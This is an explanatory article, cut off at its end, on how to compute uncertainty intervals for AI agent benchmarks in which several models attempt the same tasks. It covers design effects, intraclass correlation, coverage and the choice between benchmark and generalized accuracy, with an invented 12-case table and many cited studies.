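# Uncertainty intervals for agent benchmarks in which several models attempt the same tasks

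## What an agent benchmark records and what an interval means

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI models pursue a goal over many steps by running commands, calling tools and reacting to the results. Readers usually see one percentage per model, which depends partly on luck because different tasks, or a second run of the same tasks, would have produced a somewhat different number. An uncertainty interval is a range around that percentage that indicates how much luck could have affected it. Calculating the interval is routine when the results are independent, but in agent benchmarks they are not, because several models normally attempt the same tasks. If 10 models each attempt the same 50 tasks, for example, the 500 results cover only 50 different tasks.

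### From a task to a score

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, has a typical design. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a configuration, and a program that checks the finished work. A task might be to reproduce an experiment or repair a scientific analysis pipeline. The agent receives only the instruction. It can then inspect files, edit programs and run commands until it succeeds or its time runs out.

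The checking program is usually called the grader. In many benchmarks it checks what the agent changed rather than what the agent says it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking. The grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, graded customer-service agents largely in this way, comparing the final database with the one a correct solution leaves. The score is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Where a grader gives partial credit, the benchmark's builders may set a pass mark. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents, counts any score of at least 0.8 as a pass.

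To act as an agent, a language model needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes its outputs to tools and feeds the results back. A benchmark score therefore belongs to the model and the harness together. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. The scaffold was not the only cause of the rise, but the model was the same throughout. For this reason, *model version* here means a named, dated model together with its harness and settings. The same model under two harnesses counts as two model versions.

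An *attempt* is one execution of a model version on a task, and its *stored trace* is the saved log. Keeping these traces lets other people recompute a score later. NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluation bodies, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment. They should also record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret without them. The guidance is mainly about tests simpler than agent benchmarks, but NAAIMES considers its practices applicable to many agent benchmarks too.

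A *record* is the scored result of one attempt at one task by one model version. A *case* is the unit that the benchmark's builders sampled and gave to every model. It is usually a single task, but it can be a group of related tasks that a model tends to pass or fail together.

### The table and the list

The results fit naturally in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29,923 attempts from it. One of the leaderboard's benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 software-repair tasks and 24 models. Two of those models ran under two scaffolds, so the table has 26 columns and, if no cell is empty,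 1,300 records from only 50 tasks.

A much smaller invented table is enough to show how the calculations work. It has 12 cases and four models, A to D, and each model attempts each case once.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Models that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
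| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **6** | **4** | **27 of 48** |

Model A solved 9 cases, B solved 8, C solved 6 and D solved 4, for a total of 27 successes in 48 records. The *pooled rate*, the share of all records across models and cases that show the outcome of interest, is therefore 56.25%.

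With repeated attempts, each cell holds several records. Hsu and Lu gave 18 tasks to four models three times each, which makes 216 records for each way of running the tasks. Repeats are useful because agents are inconsistent. A model may solve one task nine times in ten and another only half the time, but a single attempt at each could record a 1 for both.

Evaluation software usually stores results as a list with one line per record, rather than as a table. Case 7 above becomes four lines (case 7, model A, 1; case 7, model B, 1; case 7, model C, 0; case 7, model D, 0), and the whole table becomes 48. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) proposed a shared file format of this sort for the whole field. The main file holds the overall scores, and an optional companion file has one line per result, including agents' tool calls. The *Log Dataframes* documentation for Inspect,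 a widely used evaluation framework, describes a similar conversion from nested logs to one row per result.

Inspect uses "task" for an entire evaluation, "sample" for one case, and "epoch" for a repeat attempt. By default, its list of samples leaves out the model's name, which is in a separate table. To see which models attempted the same case, the analyst has to join the two tables through a shared identifier or request the extra columns.

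The list is convenient, but it makes the rows of the original table easy to overlook. Most statistical routines treat each line as a separate observation unless the analyst specifies which lines belong together. Suppose someone rearranged the 27 successes in the invented table so that each case was solved by two or three models, while the models' totals stayed at 9, 8, 6 and 4. An analyst who looked only at the model and score columns would see the same list, with the same 56.25% and the same apparent precision. But in the original table, some cases are easy for every model and others are impossible for every model, so a different draw of 12 cases could shift all four models' scores at once. There is much less reason to expect that in the rearranged table.

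A fault in a benchmark task also affects every attempt at that task. After their first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that eight of their 18 task descriptions misrepresented the original tasks. Four models had each attempted every task three times in each of four ways of running it, which gave 48 records per task. Repairing the eight descriptions therefore meant repeating 384 attempts.

Publishing only totals loses more information. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run produces results for individual items, and that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the overall score. In the invented example, a reader who knew only that A solved 9 of 12 cases and B solved 8 could work out only that the number solved by both was between 5 and 8. Readers need the true figure, 7, to judge the difference between A and B properly.

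### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh set of tasks from the same source, ran the model on them and computed its score, the scores would vary around a long-run average. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of these scores, which measures how far they typically fall from that average. In practice, evaluators run the benchmark once and estimate the standard error from the results.

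For a success rate the estimate is simple, provided that the results are independent, meaning that knowing one of them is no help in guessing another. A single result that equals 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the average of n of them has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this. Since nobody knows p, the observed share of successes, written p̂, takes its place:

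SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for language model tests and derives a 95% confidence interval from it by going 1.96 standard errors either way:

95% interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that approximately describes averages of many independent results. About 95% of the area under the curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

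One of Miller's made-up models answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly. The formula gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and an interval from 64.2% to 66.8%. If the same score came from 50 independent tasks, a common size for an agent benchmark, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the interval would run from 52.3% to 78.7%. The interval is ten times as wide with a hundredth of the data because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

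The "95%" describes the method, not any particular interval. If many evaluators each drew their own tasks and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This long-run share is the method's *coverage*. The true rate is a fixed number that the interval from 52.3% to 78.7% either contains or does not, so 95% is not the probability that this interval contains it. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts reading it as that probability among the most common misreadings of confidence intervals. Specialists make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, cites a 1999 study that offered a loose version of the misreading as the correct interpretation.

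Coverage is also a test of whether a method works, because a method's actual coverage can be far from its stated coverage. Suppose a model truly solves 90% of tasks and attempts 12 independent ones. It has a 28% chance of solving all 12, in which case p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval is the single point 100%, which misses the true rate. Including the other outcomes whose intervals miss, the formula's 95% interval contains the true rate only about 71% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to the normal approximation on these grounds. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the approximation only for a large number of independent results, which language model tests rarely supply. The objection applies especially to agent benchmarks, where 50 tasks is common.

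Dependence between records is a problem in addition to the small numbers. Using the formula on all 48 records of the invented table, with n = 48, would give a *record-level interval*, which treats every record as independent. The records are not independent, because A, B and C solved every case that model D solved. Real models don't follow such a strict pattern, but they also tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between leading models' scores on the same questions at 0.3 to 0.7.

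One model's repeated attempts at a task also resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, the standard measure of this resemblance, was 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench*. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), with 15 tasks and five attempts per task, found that intervals that kept each task's attempts together were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals computed over single attempts.

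Coverage is also undefined until the evaluator decides what would vary across hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The observed percentage can estimate either accuracy, but the two need different intervals.

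### Two questions about the same table

A reader may want to know how often models like these succeed at this kind of work, perhaps to assess a dangerous capability or to decide whether any current agent is good enough for a company's job. The pooled rate of 56.25% is the natural answer, and its interval should reflect how much the rate might have differed with other cases.

Another reader wants to know which model is better. A solved one more case than B, but this reader needs to know whether A would still lead on a new set of cases. The relevant quantity is the *paired difference*, one model's score minus the other's on the same case.

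The two questions concern the same 48 records but need separate estimates of uncertainty, because the difficulty of the cases affects the two calculations differently. An unlucky draw of hard cases lowers the pooled rate by lowering all four models' success rates at once. In a comparison between A and B, the same draw lowers both models' rates, so its effect largely cancels. Hsu and Lu relied on this when they put intervals on the differences between conditions and drew no error bars on the separate success rates. In the invented table, A and B had the same result on nine of the 12 cases, so their comparison depends on cases 8, 9 and 10.

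## Why results on the same case agree, and how much precision this removes

When several models attempt the same cases, stronger agreement between results on the same case makes the pooled rate less precise. In practice, this agreement can be strong enough that adding more models, however many, would barely reduce the uncertainty.

### Where the agreement comes from

Suppose each model has its own chance of solving each case. The result of any attempt also depends on run noise, such as random sampling during text generation. This noise is independent between models A and B, but their results still tend to agree because the cases A is likely to solve tend to be ones B is likely to solve too.

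Write p_A and p_B for the two models' chances on a randomly drawn case, and X_A and X_B for their scored results. If run noise is independent once the case is given, then

Cov(X_A, X_B) = Cov(p_A, p_B)

Run noise makes each result more variable, but all of the covariance comes from the cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and each model has a 90% chance of solving an easy case and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. Each model solves 50% of cases overall. Both succeed on 81% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 41%, compared with 25% if their results were independent. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single result, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.64.

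The same calculation works for failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write the rate at which two models are both wrong as the product of their error rates plus a term for the correlation between their errors. In the invented table of 12 cases, A fails three and B fails four. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on one case (3/12 × 4/12 × 12 = 1), but both fail on two, cases 11 and 12, which gives a correlation of 0.41.

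Difficulty is probably the largest source of agreement. Hardy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results and found that tasks within a benchmark varied far more in difficulty than models did in ability. The standard deviation was 2.41 for tasks and 0.78 for models, in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model with a 50% chance of success on an average task would have a 92% chance on a task one standard deviation easier. A model one standard deviation better would have a 69% chance on the average task.

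Models can also fail together because something is wrong with the test. For example, they often share a harness, and if it handles a task badly, several models can fail that task. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model.

The models also share the instructions and the grader. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. Nearly 5% of the citations in answers about Warsaw led to local businesses in places such as Warsaw, Indiana, compared with 0.1% for Tallinn, which has no American namesake. One of the four models often asked which city the user meant, so an ambiguous instruction does not affect every model equally.

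One of the same study's two grading methods had a fault. The method searched the answers for names on a list of 939 professionals, but it could not match a name that began with an accented capital. One Baltic car salesperson was named in 19 answers and received no credit in any of them. Fixing the fault raised the measured rate for Baltic car dealers from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Similar training may add to the agreement, because unrelated companies train their models on much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. These correlations are hard to interpret, though, because an event that nobody expected pushes all three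 models' errors in the same direction however they were trained.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they shared characteristics or were both accurate. Difficulty alone would explain why both were wrong, but not so easily why they made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues compared models from the same family with models from different families, using classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activations. The errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, so shared ancestry matters, but most of the correlation remains without it.

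Run noise is not always independent across cases. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the model drew each answer independently, but found one when all questions in a pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or the worked examples placed before the question. Keeping each case's records together does not account for this dependence, because it is between cases. The calculations below assume that cases are independent, with closely related tasks counted as one case.

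### The variance of a pooled rate

Each of M models attempts each of n cases once. Let σ² be the variance of a single record and ρ the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two records of the same case.

Start with one case. The variance of the sum of its M records contains M variances, each equal to σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by M to get the average divides its variance by M²:

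Variance of one case's average = σ²/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

The pooled rate is the average over n independent cases, so its variance is smaller by a further factor of n:

Var(pooled rate) = σ²/(nM) × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance that nM independent records would have. The part in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which agreement within cases multiplies that variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent records that would give the same precision. The standard error and the width of the interval both grow by a factor equal to the square root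 of the design effect.

Rearranging the formula separates what more models can improve from what they cannot:

Var(pooled rate) = ρσ²/n + (1 − ρ)σ²/(nM)

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ²/n without more cases. The table shows the effect for 50 cases, a success rate of 50% (so σ² = 0.25) and ρ = 0.5.

| Models | Records | Standard error if records were independent | Actual standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
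|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 67 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 | Unlimited | 100 |

With 10 models, the standard error is 5.2 points, rather than the 2.2 it would be if the results were independent. Going from 10 models to 50 adds 2,000 records, but these add only about as much precision as seven independent records would. Keeping the 10 models and doubling the number of cases to 100 would reduce the standard error to 3.7 points with only 500 extra records.

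Anglin gives a similar example from text classification, where the cases are people and the records are texts they wrote. Suppose a researcher labels 400 texts, the classifier is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.1. The 95% interval extends 4.3 points either way if 40 people contribute 10 texts each, and 9.3 points if eight people contribute 50 each.

Real models differ in their success rates and in how closely they agree. The formula still works if it uses the average variance of a record around its own model's rate and the average covariance over all pairs of models. In the invented table of 12 cases and four models, these averages are 0.220 and 0.123, so ρ is 0.123 / 0.220, or 0.56. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.56, or 2.7, so the 48 records give about as much precision as 18 independent ones.

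By contrast, in the rearranged table described earlier, where two or three models solved each case, the average covariance is negative and the design effect is only 0.2. The pooled rate would be *more* precise than independence implies, because when one model failed a case, another tended to solve it. Twelve cases are too few to estimate ρ well, so both design effects are only illustrations.

### What the design effect does to a 95% interval

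A record-level interval extends 1.96 calculated standard errors in each direction. If the design effect is D, the true standard error is √D times larger, so the interval extends only 1.96/√D true standard errors. We can then calculate the interval's actual coverage from the normal distribution.

| Design effect | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 83% |
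| 4 | 67% |
| 5.9 | 58% |
| 10 | 46% |

At a design effect of 4, the record-level interval misses the true rate about one time in three instead of one time in twenty. Adding models makes this worse, because it narrows the interval towards zero width while the pooled rate still varies with the draw of cases.

Simulations by Anglin are a good check on this table. They drew samples of 5 to 50 people from an artificial population in which the true accuracy was 90% and ρ was about 0.11. When each person contributed about 30 texts, a 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect in that case is about 4.2, and the calculation above predicts 66%. With about three texts per person, the calculation predicts 92%, and an interval from resampling single texts averaged about 92%. The simulations used interval methods that handle small samples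 and high success rates better than the simple formula does, so the shortfall in the 30-text case came mainly from the grouping.

In Żatuchin's study, four models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers, or 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the effective sample size is 2,400 / 5.90 ≈ 407.

The models named an individual in 619 answers, or 25.8%. Żatuchin accounts for clustering when comparing groups of prompts, but the interval reported for this overall rate, 24.1% to 27.6%, treats all 2,400 answers as independent. At a design effect of 5.9, its coverage is about 58%. Widening it by a factor of √5.90, or 2.43, gives about 21.5% to 30.0%. Neither interval allows for the grader's errors. In a check against known names, the grader missed 38% of the mentions it should have found, so the true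 rate is probably higher than 25.8%. Comparisons between the four models need different treatment, because every model answered every prompt.

The design effect also varied within the study, from 2.3 for prompts about Poland to 8.9 for prompts about the Baltic states. The naming rates were almost the same, at 31.3% for Poland and 32.3% for the Baltic states. The record-level interval is slightly narrower for the Baltic rate because there were more Baltic answers (780 against 600). After widening to account for the design effect, the Polish interval runs from about 26% to 37% and the Baltic one from about 22% to 42%. Using a single design effect for both regions would make at least one of these intervals too wide or too narrow.

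### Agreement between repeats of one model

The 20 answers to each of these prompts came from four models with five attempts each, so the figure of 0.258 mixes two kinds of agreement. Any one answer shares its prompt with four others from the same model and 15 from other models. If K is the number of attempts per model, and the two correlations are ρ_same and ρ_cross, the design effect becomes

1 + (K − 1)ρ_same + K(M − 1)ρ_cross

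The two correlations usually differ because two attempts by one model share both the difficulty of the case and that model's strengths and weaknesses, while attempts by different models have only the difficulty and any shared faults in common. If, say, repeats by the same model correlated at 0.5 in the naming study, the correlation across models would have to be about 0.19 to produce the overall design effect of 5.9.

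Most published intraclass correlations for agents measure agreement between repeated attempts by the same model at the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models each question 64 times and calculated a separate correlation for each model. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, a set whose questions require facts from several documents. The table gives their results for two models with web search.

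| Questions | GPT-4o, repeats | GPT-5, repeats | Highest possible correlation between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | 0.561 | 0.774 | 0.66 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 0.662 | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.44 |
| FRAMES (50) | 0.735 | 0.496 | 0.60 |

The last column follows from the covariance argument. If run noise is independent, the correlation between two models, ρ_cross, cannot exceed the square root of the product of their repeat correlations. It can be much lower when different questions are hard for each model, so knowing the repeat correlations does not replace measuring ρ_cross.

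They also vary too much between benchmarks for a value from one to be used for another. GPT-5 was the more consistent of the two models on GAIA and the less consistent on FRAMES, although it was more accurate on both. The other six model configurations tested on FRAMES fell between 0.62 and 0.71. On *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the scenario accounted for only 27% to 31% of the variance in task completion within each model.

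Mustahsan and colleagues value a high intraclass correlation because it means that one run of the agent is a reliable guide to the next. But a repeat that nearly always gives the same result adds little to the precision of an average. GPT-5 attempted each of the 86 level 2 questions 64 times, which makes 5,504 records. With a correlation of 0.745, the design effect is 48 and the effective sample size is about 115. The paper gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, which would put the 95% interval at 1.3 points either side of GPT-5's 54.2%. But the interval it reports is 9.3 points either side, which is close to what variation between questions implies.

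For a fixed number of attempts, it is therefore better to try more questions than to repeat the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 attempts when the variance between questions is five times the variance between repeats. Using 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 questions 40 times each. Once every question in the benchmark has been used, only repeats can reduce the variance further, and the part they can reduce may already be small.

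### When clustering makes almost no difference

The design effect depends on the number of records per case as well as on their correlation. If each case has only one record, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is. Chatbot Arena, a website where people write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, comes very close to one record per case. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. For a given pair, over 99.9% of prompts had a single vote, and only one prompt had two.

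Lee then calculated standard errors in two ways, once as if all votes were independent and once allowing any amount of correlation between votes on the same prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. This does not show that votes on the same prompt are independent, because one vote per prompt gives no way to measure how strongly further votes on it would agree. An agent benchmark that gives 10 models the same 50 tasks has 10 records per task, so Lee's result is no reason to ignore correlation there.

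In very large groups, by contrast, even a tiny correlation matters. By Lee's calculation, a study needs 1,051 independent votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time. If all the votes belonged to one group with a correlation of 0.0001, it would need 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the variance of the mean could never fall below ρσ². Using one seed for a whole pass over a benchmark could create such a group, and an analyst who checked only for agreement within cases would miss it.

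## Deciding what the interval is about: which cases and which models

Before computing an interval, the evaluator has to decide what could have come out differently. In the invented table, models A to D succeeded in 27 of 48 attempts, or 56.25%. If the question is only how often those four models succeeded on those 12 cases in the stored attempts, that figure is exact and needs no sampling interval. The grader may have made mistakes, but resampling the records would not reveal them.

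Ye (2026) gives an extreme case in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's 100 problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so its score on that benchmark is certain, but the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. That standard error is right if the problems are treated as a sample from a large pool of similar ones, because another sample of 100 could easily contain 45 or 55 that the model can solve.

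### What "conditional on the sampled cases" can mean

The phrase "conditional on the sampled cases" leaves unclear what an interval describes. In statistics, conditioning on something normally means holding it fixed, so the cases stay the same and only the runs can vary. If the analysis also takes the stored runs and the models as given, nothing varies and the result is an exact count. But a writer may use the same phrase to mean that the interval came from resampling the cases in the benchmark, which makes the cases the random part.

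The difference in width can be large. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 software-engineering tasks and published both kinds of interval. The intervals extend 0.4 to 1.9 points either side of the score when the tasks are fixed and only the runs vary, and 3.3 to 5.5 points when the tasks are treated as a random sample. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 46.5%, with a margin of 0.4 points for these particular tasks and 3.7 points if the benchmark had used other, equally reasonable tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which ran one agent three times on 26 engineering tasks, also found a narrower interval when it resampled only the runs than when it resampled both runs and tasks.

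A paper can make clear what its intervals measure in one sentence. *CodeLift* (2026), a study of training methods for coding models, states that it resampled only the software issues, so its intervals measure variation across issues with the trained models and their attempts fixed. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, ran some agents only once. It warns that those agents' intervals reflect the make-up of the task suite, not run-to-run uncertainty. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) resampled 15 cases and states that its intervals do not describe a population of vendors.

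*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* resampled its 15 tasks and then described the intervals as applying to this task set. Caution is sensible with so few tasks, but this wording is harder to interpret because resampling tasks measures how the score might change with other tasks. An interval for these 15 tasks should include only the variation between runs.

### Four combinations of models and cases

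The same issue arises for the models as for the cases. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) treats the decision about cases and the decision about models separately, which gives four combinations. Its example is the share of pairs of leaderboard entries whose scores nearly tie, but the same four combinations apply to a pooled rate.

| Models | Cases | What the pooled rate describes or estimates | What the interval should come from |
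|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | The success rate of these models on these cases | Nothing: the rate is exact, unless runs or graders can vary |
| Fixed | Sampled | The rate these models would have over the whole source of cases | Variation between cases, with all models' records kept together |
| Sampled | Fixed | The rate that models from some population would have on these cases | Variation between models |
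| Sampled | Sampled | The rate that models from that population would have over the whole source of cases | Variation between cases and between models |

In the top row, an evaluator can still report how much the result depends on any one entry. Huang did this for 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Removing any single entry changed the share of near ties by at most 0.23 percentage points. This check is useful, but it is not a confidence interval because it does not cover entries or tasks outside the benchmark.

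Most benchmark reports fit the second row. Readers want to know about the specific models a report names, but they rarely care about the specific tasks, because they will use the models for other work. Evaluators also have no list of all models to sample from at random. Developers release models in families and design each one to differ from the last, so a future model is not another draw from the same population in any obvious sense.

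Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose this combination explicitly in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, a study of agents in a senior role, which turn material from subordinates into a decision. In one test, eight models acted as chairs of a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept each of 118 real papers. For each paper, three vague reviews argued against the decision it had actually received, and one specific review argued for it. Given only their role and task, the models followed the vague majority in 457 of 944 decisions (48%).

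Xie and colleagues resampled the papers with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the decisions on a paper together and treating the eight models as a fixed set, which gave an interval of 43% to 54%. Treating the 944 decisions as independent would have given about 45% to 52%, so the design effect is roughly 3. With eight decisions per paper, this implies a correlation between models of just under 0.3.

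The wider interval is for the average rate at which these eight models would follow the majority on other papers of the same kind. It is not designed to contain the rate of a ninth model. The average is also a poor guide to any single model, since Claude Opus 5 followed the majority on 20% of papers and GLM-5.3 on 71%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

For a single model, the only choice is which cases the interval is about. In its AI 800-3 report of February 2026, NIST calls accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

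NIST compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 models on three sets of questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows the intervals for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

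NIST found that the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy somewhat, and using a mixed model, which needs more assumptions, narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates were similar across methods.

The size of the gap depends on how consistently a model repeats its results. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. For each model, they computed an interval that treated its 495 results as independent. For the median model, this interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on these 99.

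Both errors follow from the correlation between repeats of the same problem, which had a median of 0.744:

- **For new problems**, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or 3.98, so the interval should be about √3.98 = 2.0 times as wide.
- **For the same problems**, differences in difficulty are not a source of error. Only the remaining 0.256 of the variance counts, so the interval should be about √0.256 = 0.51 times as wide.

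An interval for new problems should therefore be about four times as wide as an interval for the existing ones. If an evaluator reports the independent-results interval without saying what it refers to, it is the wrong interval for both new and existing problems.

Ye suggests choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy by purpose. Benchmark accuracy suits a score on a published benchmark, a comparison on the same problems, or an audit of a fixed collection. Generalized accuracy suits claims about a wider population of tasks that the problems represent. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do the company's work needs generalized accuracy, and the benchmark's tasks must also come from a source that resembles that work.

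### Where the cases came from

An interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the cases are a random sample from some population. How reasonable this assumption is depends on how the benchmark's builders obtained the cases.

#### A random subset of a known benchmark

Evaluators sometimes save money by running a random part of a large benchmark. The target is then the score on the whole benchmark, and the part that they have already run contributes no uncertainty. If the benchmark has N cases, the evaluator runs n of them, and the results have standard deviation σ, then

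SE = (σ / √n) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

The second factor is the *finite population correction*. If 60 cases are drawn at random from 500 and the success rate is 50%, σ is 0.5 and the standard error without the correction is 0.5/√60, or 6.5 points. The correction is √(440/499), or 0.94, which reduces the standard error to 6.1 points and the 95% interval from ±12.7 points to ±11.9. The correction narrows the interval by only 6%, even though the sample is 12% of the benchmark. An evaluator would have to run 375 of the 500 cases before the correction alone halved the standard error.

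In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took random subsets of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks and measured how far models' scores on each subset were from their scores on the full benchmark. The average error was 1.82 points with half the tasks, 3.65 with a fifth and 5.48 with a tenth. These errors are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, as the formula predicts for large N. Without the correction, the predicted ratio would be 1 to 1.6 to 2.2.

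Even with the correction, results on the same case are still correlated across models. Ling and colleagues derive the same kind of floor as in the variance formula for a pooled rate, multiplied by the correction. With 60 cases out of 500 and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a rate pooled over 10 models is 4.5 points, and it would still be 4.3 points with unlimited models.

Ling and colleagues worked from a fixed table of scores, so choosing the subset was the only source of error. If the target is instead a model's long-run success rate on the 500 cases, the runs are random too, and the correction applies only to the variation between cases:

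Variance = (variance between cases / n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) + run noise / n

Here the variance between cases is the variance in the model's chance of success across cases, and run noise is the average variance of repeated attempts at the same case. Suppose the total variance is 0.25 and about a quarter of it (0.064) is run noise, as in the median result of Zhou and colleagues. With 60 of the 500 cases, correcting only the variance between cases gives a standard error of 6.2 points, and correcting the whole variance gives 6.1, so the choice hardly matters. But if the evaluator runs all 500 cases once, correcting the whole variance gives a standard error of zero. The true figure is √(0.064/500), or 1.1 points, because another run would give a slightly different score.

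#### A random draw from a wider source

Suppose a company has 200,000 support requests from last year and draws 60 of them at random as test cases. The correction is then 0.9998, so the evaluator can ignore it and use the ordinary formula. The ordinary formula also works when the tasks come from a program that can generate an unlimited supply of them. In both cases the interval has a clear meaning because the source of the tasks is clear. But the interval covers only that source. Next year's requests may differ from last year's, and a larger sample of last year's requests would not account for the difference.

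#### Hand-picked cases

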